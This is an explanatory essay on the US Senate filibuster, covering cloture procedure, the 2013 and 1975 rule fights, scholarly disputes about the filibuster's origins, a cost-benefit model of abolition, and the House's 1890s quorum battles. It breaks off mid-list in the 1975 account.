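# The erosion of the US Senate filibuster and the pressure to abolish costly minority vetoes

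## What is the filibuster, and what power does it give a minority?

A filibuster is an attempt to block or delay a vote in the United States Senate by keeping debate from ending. Senators may speak for as long as they like on most matters, and the Senate cannot vote on a bill while any of them still wants to debate it. They can end debate through a vote called cloture, but for most legislation this takes 60 of the 100 senators, while the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. A minority of 41 can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support.

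A bill must pass both chambers of Congress, the Senate and the House of Representatives, before the president can sign it into law. Each state elects two senators for six-year terms, and about a third of the seats come up for election every two years. The party with more seats is the majority, and its leader largely decides what the chamber takes up. Republicans hold 53 seats in the Senate that sits until January 2027. The other 47 senators are 45 Democrats and two independents who sit with them, according to Ajker Patrika's *Democrats Regain US Senate Control Flipping Key Republican Strongholds* (2026). Democrats won the majority in the November 2026 election, and NEPM's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) puts their incoming majority at 56 seats. A presiding officer, formally the vice president but usually a senator standing in, calls on senators to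 speak and rules on disputes about procedure. Senators can appeal those rulings to a vote of the whole chamber.

The Senate writes its own standing rules. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, counted 44 of them in about 70 pages, most of them very general. The House adopts its rules again at the start of each two-year Congress. The Senate's rules carry over, so a new majority inherits the existing ones, including Rule XXII, which sets out cloture.

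### One bill in a Senate of 53 to 47

Suppose all 53 Republicans support a bill and all 47 of their opponents are against it. The majority leader starts with a motion to proceed, which asks the Senate to take up the bill. A simple majority can adopt that motion, but Riddick's *Consideration*, a chapter of the Senate's procedure manual, explains that senators may debate it first. The opponents can therefore filibuster before the bill reaches the floor.

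If no senator objected, the leader could skip all this by unanimous consent. Here 47 object, so he needs cloture. The steps are in the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*:

1. Sixteen senators sign a motion to close debate and present it.
2. The Senate waits. The vote comes one hour after the Senate meets on the next calendar day but one, so a motion filed on Monday ripens on Wednesday.
3. The clerk calls the roll to establish that a majority of senators is present, and the Senate votes without debate on whether to bring debate to a close. This takes three-fifths of the senators "duly chosen and sworn", which is 60 unless more than one seat is vacant.
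4. If cloture succeeds, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. No senator may speak for more than one of them, and motions meant only to delay are out of order.
5. The Senate votes on the question itself.

With 53 votes, the leader fails at the third step because he needs 60. He can file another cloture motion the next day, but it will also fail unless he gains seven votes.

If seven opponents do cross over, the 30 hours of debate lead only to a vote on whether to take the bill up. The bill itself is then open to debate, and opponents can start a second filibuster, which the leader can end only by repeating the same steps and finding 60 votes again. Even with 60 votes both times, a cloture motion filed on a Monday leads to final passage on Tuesday of the following week, if the Senate sits only on weekdays and the 30 hours run overnight. Rule XXII has a quicker route for the motion to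 proceed, with a cloture vote after one day and no further debate if it succeeds. The 16 signatures must then include both party leaders and seven more senators from each side, so a majority can use this route only if its opponents are willing to help.

The final vote on the bill requires only a simple majority of the senators present, not 60 votes. The 53 had enough votes to pass it from the beginning but lacked a way to reach that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2017) notes that cloture is the only procedure by which senators can vote to end a debate without also rejecting what they are debating. A motion to table can't be debated and needs only a simple majority, but tabling an amendment kills it.

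Under the third step, 41 senators can block cloture by withholding their votes, because at most 59 remain of the 60 that cloture needs. The 41 need not even turn up. The threshold is a share of all senators, not of those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote, while every supporter has to be present. The current minority of 47 could lose six members and still block. The Republicans will have 44 seats from January and could lose three, so the Democrats are four votes short of overcoming a filibuster, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.

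The filibuster can work as a veto in practice, though the text of Rule XXII does not seem to grant one. Legislative Procedure's *How to Move the Senate from Debate to Decision* argues that it is not a veto, because the rule protects a right to speak, no group of senators can speak forever, and the Senate has merely fallen into the habit of treating a failed cloture vote as the defeat of the bill. But senators today rarely have to hold the floor, since the threat to withhold cloture is usually enough (the "silent filibuster"), and for a bill with 53 supporters the habit has the same effect as a veto.

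### The thresholds today

The 60-vote requirement for ending debate applies only to most legislation. On 21 November 2013, the Senate lowered the requirement for most nominations to a majority of those voting (Beth, Rybicki and Greene 2018, *Cloture Attempts on Nominations*), and in 2017 it did the same for Supreme Court nominees. Senators left the text of Rule XXII unchanged and voted by simple majority to reinterpret it, a manoeuvre known as the nuclear option. Budget reconciliation, a procedure with limited debate for certain tax and spending bills, needs no cloture vote. The highest threshold applies to changes to the text of the Senate's rules, where ending debate takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote (Congressional Research Service, *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress*).

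| Matter before the Senate | Votes needed to end debate | Votes needed to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Most legislation | 60 (three-fifths of all senators) | Simple majority |
| Nominations | Simple majority of those voting | Simple majority |
| Budget reconciliation bills | No vote needed; a statute limits debate | Simple majority |
| Changes to the text of the standing rules | Two-thirds of those voting (67 of 100) | Simple majority |

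### A power to refuse

The filibuster lets a minority block bills but not pass them, and it gives the minority little power to choose what the Senate discusses. Of 628 motions to proceed between 1979 and 2014, all but 28 were made by the majority leader or apparently at his direction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2015). But the minority can demand concessions in return for its votes. If a filibuster is likely, the majority leader may decide not to call a bill up, or the bill's supporters may accept changes they do not want (Congressional Research Service, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, 2017).

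A dispute from early 2026 shows how much power the filibuster gives a minority. After federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota, Senate Democrats refused to advance money for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and parts of Customs and Border Protection until the agencies changed their practices. They wanted better training, body-worn cameras and a ban on face masks. The Republicans could not reach 60 votes without them, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, shut down on 14 February. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) reports that the Democrats won a concession in late March, when the Senate agreed unanimously to fund the whole department except the agencies in dispute. The House, where a simple majority is enough, passed a bill funding all of it. In mid-April the department was still shut,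 and Republicans were trying to pass the missing funding through budget reconciliation.

So the Democrats had held back the money, but they had not obtained any body cameras. For that they would have needed a bill of their own, a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. Blocking funding also does more harm than blocking a new programme, which leaves the existing law in force and only disappoints the majority. If a minority blocks money that has run out, part of the government stops, and this harms people with no part in the dispute. Airport security staff, who belong to the same department, went weeks without wages. The power to refuse is worth most, and probably causes most resentment, when the other side needs a new law just to keep the government running.

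The same 60-vote threshold was holding up the SAVE America Act, a bill President Trump badly wanted, which would require voters to show identification and proof of citizenship. The House had passed it, and Trump pressed the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to end the filibuster and pass the bill on a party-line vote.

He could make that demand because the filibuster is part of the Senate's own procedure. The Constitution does not mention it and lets each chamber set its own rules. By contrast, the Constitution itself requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. A Senate majority cannot change these requirements by itself, because amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states. But a minority can use the filibuster to block a bill only as long as the majority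 leaves the procedure in place.

### Did anyone intend it?

There is little historical support for Thune's defense of the filibuster that "This is the way the Founders designed the Senate". AMAC's *Six Weeks Left* (2026), a piece from a conservative advocacy group that wants the rule gone, quotes the remark from a television interview in order to attack him. Alexander Hamilton complained in *Federalist* No. 22 that supermajority requirements "give a minority a negative upon the majority". Talking to delay is as old as the Senate. In September 1789, Senator William Maclay wrote in his diary that the Virginians meant "to talk away the time" and so stop a bill. But the fact that some senators tried the tactic in the first session doesn't show that the Founders designed the Senate to work that way.

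The best-known account of the filibuster's origin is *The history of the filibuster*, the political scientist Sarah Binder's 2010 testimony to a Senate committee. According to Binder, the House and Senate had nearly identical rulebooks in 1789, and both included the "previous question" motion, which members used to decide whether to vote on the main question now. The House still uses it to end debate by simple majority. In 1805 Vice President Aaron Burr advised the Senate to tidy its rules and singled out this motion as redundant, and senators dropped it in 1806 without intending to protect minorities. Binder says the first real filibuster came only in 1837, and that when Senate leaders later tried to restore the motion, opponents could filibuster the attempt.

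Some critics of the filibuster go further than she does. Bondurant (2011), writing in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, treats the early motion as a way for a majority to stop debate, which would mean that the Senate had majority rule in 1789 and later lost it. The evidence for this is thin. The law professors Catherine Fisk and Erwin Chemerinsky, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *The previous question*, found it unclear whether the motion served to force votes or to put off awkward subjects, and noted that both sides of the dispute agree that senators seldom used it. According to Thomas Jefferson's manual of procedure, if the motion carried, the Senate had to vote at once, without further debate, but in practice senators generally used it to postpone a matter.

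Koger, in *Aaron Burr is not to blame for the Senate filibuster*, rejects the whole story. The House kept the previous question motion, yet it faced far more obstruction in the nineteenth century than the Senate did. The House's motion did not originally end debate either. In February 1811, during a filibuster over trade, the House carried the previous question and members began debating again, as was their custom. One member then objected that the motion ought to end debate, which reversed its accepted meaning, and the majority established the new meaning. Koger attributes the change to a majority that had lost patience and reinterpreted its rules, not to the motion's wording, and argues that senators could have done the same at any time.

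Binder had answered an earlier version of this objection in Washington Monthly's *Back to 1806* (2012). She grants that the motion did not serve to cut off debate before 1806, but argues that this is why its loss was an accident, since senators could not have known how the House would later use it. She argues that having the motion was necessary for majority rule, even if it was not sufficient. Her main example is the House's crackdown on obstruction in 1890, when she says Speaker Thomas Reed used the previous question to force through his new rules. Koger, citing the *Congressional Record*, says that no such vote took place on those rules and that rulings from the chair had already broken the obstruction. His account is more specific on this point, and it removes much of the support for her claim that the motion was necessary.

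Binder and Koger agree that nobody in 1806 set out to create a minority veto. They disagree about whether inherited rules have stopped Senate majorities from ending the filibuster, or whether it has lasted because most senators wanted it. Schickler and Wawro, who have also written a book on the filibuster, identify this as the question still open. The failed attempts to restore the motion give some support to both views. Leaders often gave up when they saw a filibuster coming, which fits Binder's view. But in 1918 the Senate voted on a previous question motion limited to the war and rejected it by 41 to 34, which fits Koger's. Koger's strongest evidence is recent. Narrow majorities cut back the filibuster by reinterpreting Rule XXII in 2013, 2017 and 2019, and he reasons that earlier majorities could have done the same. That inference may be a little hasty, since a majority that does not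 believe it has a power is unlikely to use it. However, earlier senators did have the House's example of 1811 to suggest that they had this power.

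## How can a simple majority end the filibuster, and why would it wait?

A simple majority can end the filibuster because it makes the final decision on what the Senate's rules mean. A senator who thinks the chamber is breaking a rule raises a point of order. The presiding officer rules on it, with advice from the Senate's non-partisan parliamentarian. If a senator appeals, the Senate votes on the ruling, and the result becomes a precedent for later rulings. Most of the Senate's procedure consists of such decisions. According to Palmer's *Changing Senate Rules or Procedures* (2005), the published precedents fill 1,564 pages, about 20 times the length of the standing rules.

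### The votes of 21 November 2013

Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, used this power to get a vote on Patricia Millett, President Obama's nominee to the federal appeals court in Washington. A cloture vote on her nomination had failed on 31 October, with 55 senators in favour and 38 against. Reid at once entered a motion to reconsider it, so that the Senate could vote again without a new cloture motion and another two-day wait. The Congressional Record (2013) gives the exchange on the floor three weeks later:

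1. Reid asked the Senate to go back to the failed cloture vote. It agreed by 57 to 43, after rejecting a Republican motion to adjourn until five o'clock.
2. Before the new cloture vote began, Reid raised a point of order. He claimed that under Rule XXII a majority was enough for cloture on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court.
3. Patrick Leahy, who was presiding, ruled against him: "Under the rules, the point of order is not sustained." Leahy was a Democrat and had signed the cloture motion for Millett, but the rule requires three-fifths.
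4. Reid appealed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, asked how many votes it would take to overturn the ruling, and Leahy answered that a majority of those voting would do.
5. The Senate voted on whether the ruling should stand. Forty-eight senators voted yes and 52 voted no. Leahy voted against his own ruling.
6. McConnell then raised the opposite point of order, that ending debate on a nomination takes three-fifths. Leahy ruled against him as well, citing the precedent the Senate had just set. McConnell appealed and lost by 52 to 48.

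The Senate's vote made Reid's claim about Rule XXII correct, although it had been wrong when he made it. The Senate then repeated the cloture vote on Millett, and 55 senators again voted in favour, which was now enough after falling five short in October. When McConnell raised his point again on another nomination on 10 December, the chair relied on the precedent of 21 November to answer him (Congressional Record, 2013).

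The plan depended on Reid raising his point of order while a cloture motion was before the Senate. The Senate doesn't allow debate on a cloture motion, and an appeal that arises from a question closed to debate is itself closed to debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations* identifies this as the key procedural detail. If the appeal had been open to debate, as appeals usually are, the Republicans could have filibustered it, and Reid would have needed 60 votes to stop them. Apparently, no senator had previously appealed a ruling between a motion to reconsider and a cloture vote.

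In 2005 Republicans had considered a different method, in which the chair would rule in the majority's favour and the majority would table the minority's appeal, which it can do without debate. Beth (2005), in *"Entrenchment" of Senate Procedure and the "Nuclear Option" for Change*, explained that the chair is supposed to follow precedent, which only the Senate as a whole may change, so a chair who ruled for the majority would be exceeding his authority. If he ruled properly, against the majority, the majority would have to win an appeal that the minority could filibuster, because tabling the appeal would leave the ruling in place. In 2013 Leahy followed the rule and ruled against the majority, but the Republicans had no chance to debate the appeal.

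### Why it did not take two-thirds

Before the decisive vote, McConnell had Leahy confirm that ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of those voting. But that requirement applies only to proposals to amend the text of the rules, and Reid had not made one.

Reformers who tried to change the text of the Senate's rules faced two obstacles, which Beth together calls "entrenchment". First, opponents can filibuster a proposal to limit filibusters. Second, the old rules carry over to each new Congress, and since 1959 they have included a provision that senators may change them only by the procedure in the rules themselves. A majority that reinterprets a rule avoids both obstacles because it never has to end debate on a rules amendment.

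The Congressional Research Service explains that the new precedent changed only the number of votes needed for cloture. A contested nomination still has to go through the other steps of the cloture process.

### Is it a breach of the rules?

Some supporters prefer the name "constitutional option", since the Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules. They argue that the majority cannot use this power if a minority can block any vote on the rules, and that an earlier Senate should not be able to take the power away from a later one. Richard Nixon, presiding as vice president in 1957, said he believed the Senate could adopt new rules by any procedure a majority approved. He stressed that this was a personal opinion and not a ruling, and the Senate tabled the motion he was discussing. Defenders of the existing rules reply that only a third of the seats come up at each election, so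 the Senate and its rules continue from one Congress to the next.

In 2013 McConnell accused the Democrats of breaking the rules to change them. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, had made much the same complaint in a January debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Extension of Morning Business* (2013). He quoted a warning by the former majority leader Robert Byrd against letting a majority adopt rules "even though the rules say it takes 67 votes". Beth was concerned that once a majority has set aside the principle that the chair follows precedent, or that the rules stay in force, any later majority may be able to do the same on another subject.

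The critics are right about the text, since nobody could read "three-fifths" as "a majority". The constitutional argument is that a majority may change the rule, which doesn't support Reid's claim that the rule already meant what he wanted. Reid said in his defense that the Senate had changed its rules 18 times in 36 years by sustaining or overturning rulings, but this count is not much help unless we know how many of those decisions contradicted a rule's plain words. Still, the critics have shown at most that the majority acted wrongly, not that it lacked the power to act, because the Senate is the final authority on its own rules and no outside body corrected it.

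### Does the minority's power depend on the majority?

The filibuster has lasted a long time even though a majority can lower the threshold in a single day. The political scientists Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler explain this by remote majoritarianism, the idea that minority blocking rights last only while a majority prefers to keep them. The majority may lose on a particular bill, but it keeps indirect control through its power over the procedure.

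Wawro and Schickler draw their evidence largely from the period before 1917, when the Senate had no cloture rule. In *Where's the Pivot?* (2004), they tested competing theories about how large a coalition a bill needed. Their book *Filibuster* (2006) concluded that simple majorities could generally pass major laws, even though any senator could talk without limit. Schickler and Wawro report in *The Past and Future of the Senate Filibuster* that nine of the 19 major tariff bills the Senate passed between 1828 and 1932 had less than 60 per cent support, as did a fifth of the landmark laws passed between 1881 and 1917.

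The same brief, from August 2012, states that a determined majority could change the rules through a point of order, and that senators themselves are "the true obstacle". Reid showed 15 months later that a majority had this power, though he used a different procedure from the one the brief describes. The brief also suggests that senators hold back because the filibuster makes each of them important even in the minority. It also gives moderates an excuse, because they can tell their party's supporters that a majority vote on a divisive bill was impossible.

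The historical figures are good evidence that majorities could usually outlast obstruction, but only indirect evidence that they could have abolished it whenever they liked, which the theory requires. The figures cover only laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that a majority dropped because it expected a filibuster. Blocking a bill then also meant holding the floor for days, so a minority that gave up may have been exhausted rather than afraid that the majority would change the rules.

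Sarah Binder, Anthony Madonna and Steven Smith replied to the theory in *Going Nuclear, Senate Style* (2007). They argue that inherited rules, and the difficulty of changing them, do constrain majorities. On this view, a majority may want to end the filibuster but be unable to do so on terms it will accept.

Palmer recounts an episode from 1969 that gives them some support. Reformers wanted to lower the cloture threshold, and Vice President Hubert Humphrey ruled that a simple majority could end debate on taking up their proposal. The Senate voted for cloture by 51 to 47, but later that day it overturned Humphrey's ruling by 53 to 45. So at least six senators who voted to end the debate were unwilling to do it through such a ruling. In 2013, three Democrats, Levin, Joe Manchin and Mark Pryor, similarly voted to end debate on Millett but also to uphold the three-fifths threshold. Reid had enough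 votes without them, whereas in 1969 such senators had decided the outcome.

In 1969, a majority of 53 senators chose to keep the old threshold, which a defender of remote majoritarianism can cite in support of the theory. But the theory is rather easy to satisfy if every reluctance to use the nuclear option counts as a preference for the filibuster, and the two sides then disagree about little except what to call that reluctance. It is more useful to ask how much the drawbacks of changing the rules matter to senators compared with their other concerns.

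### A rule for when the veto falls

Suppose a senator in the majority is deciding whether to vote to end the filibuster. Let B be the value to her of what the minority is blocking now. Only measures that would otherwise become law count towards B, so a bill that the House or the president would stop anyway adds nothing. Let L be the loss she expects from having no filibuster when her party is next in the minority. Let R be the cost of retaliation by the other side. She should vote to abolish the veto when

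B > L + R.

L and R both come from the other party, but L arises later, when that party has a majority and passes laws that the senator could once have blocked. R begins at once, while she is still in the majority. The Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent, which Palmer notes may be harder to get from a minority that feels it has lost its traditional rights. Without unanimous consent, for example, the Senate can take up nominations only one at a time.

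As an example with invented numbers, suppose the senator sees a 50 per cent chance that her party will be in the minority after the next election, and that she would lose 12 if it were in the minority without a filibuster. Then L is 0.5 × 12 = 6. If R is 3, L and R add up to 9, so the filibuster survives if B is 8 but falls if B is 10.

| Invented case | B | L | R | L + R | Filibuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
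| Even chance of losing the majority | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Survives |
| Same chance, but more at stake now | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Falls |
| Certain to lose the majority | 10 | 12 | 3 | 15 | Survives |
| Even chance of losing it, and an even chance that the other party would then end the filibuster itself | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Falls |

Keeping the filibuster protects the senator later only if the other party also keeps it. In the last case, she thinks there is an even chance that it won't, so her restraint is worth half as much and L falls from 6 to 3. She now votes to abolish the filibuster to pass measures worth only 8, which were not enough to persuade her in the first case. Two parties that distrust each other could therefore end a filibuster that both would rather keep.

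The political scientists' dispute is, in effect, about the size of R. Remote majoritarianism is most distinctive if R is small, because the filibuster then lasts only when senators value it for themselves. Binder, Madonna and Smith have the stronger argument if R is often large enough to stop a majority that would otherwise end the filibuster.

In his speech on the morning of the 2013 vote, McConnell tried to raise the Democrats' estimates of L. He told them "you may regret it a lot sooner than you think", and complained that some of the newer Democrats had served "exactly zero days in the minority". Whether or not he was right about those senators, his point about estimating L is reasonable, because people can easily underrate a protection they have never had to use.

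### The vote that decides

The party leader cannot abolish the filibuster alone, so the outcome does not depend only on his own B, L and R. If we rank the senators from most to least eager to abolish it, the 51st decides the outcome when all 100 vote and the vice president has no tie to break. A majority of 53 can therefore lose at most two of its members. If the leader puts B at 15 but the 51st senator puts it at 8, with the same costs as in the first case, the filibuster survives.

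The deciding senator is often a moderate, and a moderate may not want what the leader would do with the extra power. Krehbiel and Krehbiel (2023), in *The Manchin Paradox*, ask why the senator who would decide every close vote under simple-majority rule should prefer a supermajority. They named the puzzle after Manchin, who defended the filibuster while his own party held the majority. Fong (2023), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms*, explains their answer with an example about the minimum wage, which starts at $7.25 an hour:

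| Group | Preferred wage | Highest wage they would accept over $7.25 | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberals | $15 | $20 | 40 |
| Moderate liberals | $11 | $12 | 15 |
| Moderate conservatives | $10 | $11 | 15 |
| Extreme conservatives | No minimum wage | None | 30 |

The majority leader, an extreme liberal, controls which proposals reach the floor, so the other senators can only accept his offer or keep the present wage. Without a filibuster, he needs a simple majority. He offers $12, the most that the moderate liberals will accept, and it passes with 55 votes. With a filibuster, he needs 60 votes, so he also has to satisfy the moderate conservatives. He offers $11, and it passes with 70 votes. The moderate liberals get exactly the wage they wanted because of the filibuster.

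For these senators, abolishing the filibuster would make the result worse, so B is negative. They would keep it even if they expected never to be in the minority and did not fear retaliation. B is positive for the leader, who would gain a dollar an hour by abolishing it.

This depends on how the senators divide. A moderate leader would offer $11 with or without a filibuster. If 11 of the 15 moderate conservatives turned against any increase, only 59 senators would accept a higher wage, so a filibuster would keep it at $7.25. The moderate liberals prefer $12 to $7.25, so their B would become positive. The Krehbiels' explanation is therefore more convincing where the filibuster leads to a compromise than where the minority refuses every version of a bill, which is more likely when the parties have few moderates left.

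### What would count against it

To test the decision rule, one has to estimate B, L and R before the vote, for example from election forecasts, from the bills that the House has passed and the president would sign, and from what the minority has threatened to do. Working them out from the result would make the rule worthless, because anyone can say after a filibuster survives that the deciding senator must have been very afraid of losing the majority.

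Given such estimates, the rule would fail if the deciding senator had much to gain from ending the filibuster and little to fear from the next election or from retaliation, but still voted to keep it. It would also fail if a majority abolished the filibuster for a minor measure just before an election it expected to lose. Evidence that most senators wanted to abolish the filibuster but couldn't get a vote on it would count against remote majoritarianism in particular and support Binder, Madonna and Smith.

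Principle is harder to account for. A senator might accept that she would gain from ending the filibuster but refuse because she thinks it wrong to override a written rule, as Levin's objection suggests he did. One could count her conscience as another disadvantage of ending it, but if one adds a new disadvantage whenever a prediction fails, no vote could ever be evidence against the predictive rule.

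A party with a secure majority would be the best test of the Krehbiels' account. If fear of being in the minority protects the filibuster, such a party should abolish it once the benefit of passing the blocked measures outweighs the harm from retaliation. If the Krehbiels are right, the party's moderates may still keep the filibuster as a defence against their own leader.

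## What happened when earlier minorities made blocking expensive?

Between 1890 and 1894 the House of Representatives abolished a minority veto, brought it back and abolished it again, so its history is a good test of the rule B > L + R. The Senate curbed the filibuster in 1917 and 1975, after minorities had stopped measures that most senators supported, but both times it left a large minority able to block.

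### The House and its silent members

The Constitution requires a majority of each chamber, known as a quorum, to be present before the chamber can do business. For most of the nineteenth century, the House checked for a quorum on contested votes by calling the roll, and the clerk counted only the members who answered. Members of the minority could sit silently in their seats and leave the House officially without a quorum, a tactic known as the disappearing quorum.

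Oleszek's *A Pre-Twentieth Century Look at the House Committee on Rules* explains how members could keep blocking a vote indefinitely by not answering. Suppose 126 members vote yes, 7 vote no and 152 stay silent. Only 133 of the 285 have answered, ten short of a quorum, so the vote has no effect. The House can either adjourn or call the roll to find out who is there. The silent members answer that call, which restores the quorum, but they fall silent again when the House repeats the vote.

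A party with a large majority could ignore this tactic, because its own members made up a quorum. A party with a narrow majority had to keep nearly all of its members in the chamber. The tactic took the minority almost no effort, since nobody had to make a speech. Tuchman reports in *Czar Of The House* that it brought the House of the late 1880s to a standstill for two weeks. Thomas Reed, a Republican from Maine, estimated that 300 of the roughly 400 roll calls in that Congress's last session were obstruction, which amounted to a month spent reading out names.

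Members also delayed business by making repeated motions. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 4* lists 101 roll calls in a single legislative day in 1854, during the struggle over Kansas and Nebraska. In 1858 a member from Virginia asked to be excused from voting on whether to excuse a colleague from voting on whether to excuse another colleague from voting, and the Speaker held that he was entitled to ask.

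Whichever party was out of power used these methods, as Reed's biographer James Grant explains in WVTF's *The Most Important Politician You've Never Heard Of* (2011). So each party had a reason to keep them. In February 1875 Democrats broke the quorum to stop a Republican bill on elections, and a Republican asked the Speaker, James Blaine, to count the silent members. Blaine, also a Republican, refused, warning that a Speaker with such a power would put the House "on the very brink of a volcano".

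The Republicans had already lost the next House, so within days they would need the tactic themselves. In the decision rule's terms, L was high. But the reason Blaine gave was that presiding officers in state legislatures had committed fraud by declaring quorums that the roll did not show. The timing fits the rule well but does not prove that he was thinking about the next Congress.

### Reed counts them

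Reed had opposed counting silent members when a Democrat proposed it around 1880. By January 1890 he was Speaker, and the Republicans held the House by 168 to 160, only three more than a quorum by Tuchman's count. They wanted a higher tariff, federal supervision of elections in the South, and to seat four Republicans, two of them Black, who claimed to have won southern districts. The Democrats could stop all of it whenever a few Republicans were ill or travelling. This harmed the four claimants and the voters who had given the Republicans a majority. Reed asked what use an election was if the losers could still decide what passed.

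On 29 January the House voted on whether to take up a disputed seat in West Virginia. Members cast 161 votes in favour and at most two against, a few short of a quorum. Reed then told the clerk to record as present 41 members he could see in the chamber who had not answered. When one of them denied that Reed had the right to do this, Reed asked whether he denied being present.

He argued that the Constitution lets the House compel absent members to attend, which would be pointless if they could come and still not count toward a quorum. He pointed out that the House had often passed bills on votes too small for a quorum when nobody objected, so it must have assumed that presence was enough. He also cited rulings by Democratic presiding officers in New York in 1883 and in Tennessee in 1885, where the ruling was against silent Republicans.

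Charles Crisp, a Georgia Democrat, appealed. The next day the House tabled his appeal by 162 to 0, with 167 members not voting. But 162 was not a quorum either, so the vote that upheld Reed's method was valid only if one accepted the method. The Democrats could fairly call this circular, but under the old practice the House could not have decided the question at all while they kept silent.

Crisp's better objection was that nobody could check whether the members the Speaker claimed to see were present. Robert La Follette, a Wisconsin Republican, answered that the majority could, by refusing to uphold him. That was little comfort to a minority, and the danger of a false count was real. In February 1891 a Democrat complained that two members on Reed's lists had not been in the hall, and the House struck both names. Each list still had enough names for a quorum. Because the clerk recorded the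 names, members could at least challenge them.

Reed could not be sure of his own party either. The *Washington Post* had reported that Joseph Cannon, his closest lieutenant, was against counting, and Reed had decided to resign from Congress if he lost. According to Tuchman, he expected the Democrats to become so abusive that the Republicans would rally to him. The Republicans did rally, so the Democrats' retaliation helped to unite the majority rather than deter it.

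The Democrats then tried to leave. Reed ordered the doors locked, and one Texan kicked his way out. By 3 February all the Democrats were staying away, so Reed could no longer reach a quorum by counting silent members. The Republicans had to form a quorum by themselves, and they carried in two sick colleagues on cots. They seated their candidate by 166 to 0.

The House wrote Reed's method into its rules on 14 February. The new rules also let the Speaker refuse motions meant only to delay, and they cut the quorum to 100 in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which the entire House debates and amends bills. That figure still appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*. The minority could still debate and vote, but it had lost its veto. The same Congress went on to pass more than 600 public bills.

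### The Democrats restore the veto and abolish it again

New York importers soon challenged the new method in court. They objected to a duty on worsted cloth and argued that the House had never validly passed the act behind it. Only 138 members had voted for the bill, and Reed had counted another 74 as present to reach 212. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act in *United States v. Ballin*, decided on 29 February 1892. It held that the Constitution requires a majority to be present but lets the House choose any reasonably certain way of establishing that. It also described the power to make rules as "a continuous power", which the House does not exhaust by using it once.

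The justices said they were judging the rule the House adopted in February 1890, not what a Speaker may do on his own authority. *Hinds' Precedents* therefore goes too far in treating the ruling as approval of what Reed did that January. The justices also declined to consider whether the rule was wise.

By then the Democrats had won the election of 1890 and dropped the rule, and Crisp, now Speaker, had gone back to leaving silent members out of the quorum count. His majority was large enough to supply a quorum alone, so the restored veto hardly hindered it. In the next Congress the majority fell by half and the party split over silver coinage. Reed, leading the minority, demanded one roll call after another while his Republicans sat silent. On 17 April 1894 the Democrats gave in and went back to counting silent members.

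Their version met Crisp's old objection by requiring two members, one from each side where possible, to stand at the clerk's desk and note who was in the hall. The Republicans won the House back later that year and returned to the 1890 wording.

These four years are probably the best historical evidence for the decision rule. Crisp and his party restored the veto when it did them little harm and abolished it when it stopped their bills. B had risen, but L was small, even though the country was in a depression and the Democrats had good reason to fear the next election. The Republicans had already abolished the veto once, and nobody could expect them to leave it in place for a Democratic minority, so keeping it would have protected the Democrats very little.

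### The Senate acts against a dozen, 1917

Early in 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, and President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for authority to arm American merchant ships. The Senate still had no cloture rule, so about a dozen senators who opposed entering the war were able to keep the debate going until the session expired on 4 March, and the bill died. The delay left ships' crews exposed and denied the president a measure that most senators supported. Wilson publicly blamed "a little group of willful men", which damaged their reputations, and demanded a new rule.

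The Senate adopted a cloture rule within days, by 76 to 3. Two-thirds of those voting could now invoke cloture, after which each senator had one hour to speak. The Senate had 96 members, so if all of them voted it took 33 to block a bill, far more than the dozen who had filibustered. Their filibuster led the Senate to end the right to unlimited debate, but it didn't keep guns off the ships, because Wilson armed them on his own authority.

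In 1917, 76 senators voted for a cloture rule with a two-thirds threshold. According to Binder's 2010 testimony, at least 40 senators had supported cloture by simple majority, but reformers dropped the idea in return for opponents' promise not to obstruct the weaker rule. On her account, the old procedure shaped the reform because opponents could have filibustered it. But 40 was not a majority of the 96 senators, and a year later the Senate voted down majority cloture even for the duration of the war. More senators seem to have wanted protection from obstruction by a very small group than wanted majority rule.

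Cloture was rare for the next half-century. Senators first invoked it in 1919, on the Treaty of Versailles, and then rejected the treaty. In 1949 the Senate extended cloture to procedural motions but raised the threshold to two-thirds of all senators and exempted rules changes from cloture. In 1959 it returned the threshold to two-thirds of those voting and removed the exemption.

### The Senate wins majority rule and gives it back, 1975

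Under these rules southern senators could hold up civil rights bills for a long time and kill some of them. In 1946 a bill against discrimination in employment had majority support but failed after weeks of obstruction, leaving Black workers without its protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed only after 60 days of consideration and a vote of 71 to 29 for cloture.

Reformers tried again and again to lower the threshold at the start of a new Congress, arguing that the Constitution gave a majority the right to vote on the rules. The Senate rejected the claim in 1967 and 1969. In 1971 the chair followed the 1969 decision, and the Senate upheld him. Beth describes how they finally won in 1975, and how little they could do with the victory:

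1. Supporters offered a single motion to take up a change to the cloture rule and to vote on taking it up at once, without debate and by simple majority.
2. Opponents raised a point of order that the existing rules did not allow this. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller put the question to the Senate.
3. Supporters moved to table the point of order, which needed no debate. The Senate agreed, and so endorsed for the first time the claim that a simple majority could end debate on a rules change.
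4. Opponents demanded that the Senate split the motion into its two parts. The first part, on its own, was an ordinary motion to proceed, which senators could debate. They began a filibuster against it.
5. The two sides agreed on a weaker reform. As part of the deal the Senate reconsidered its decision to table, reversed it, and upheld the opponents' original point of order.

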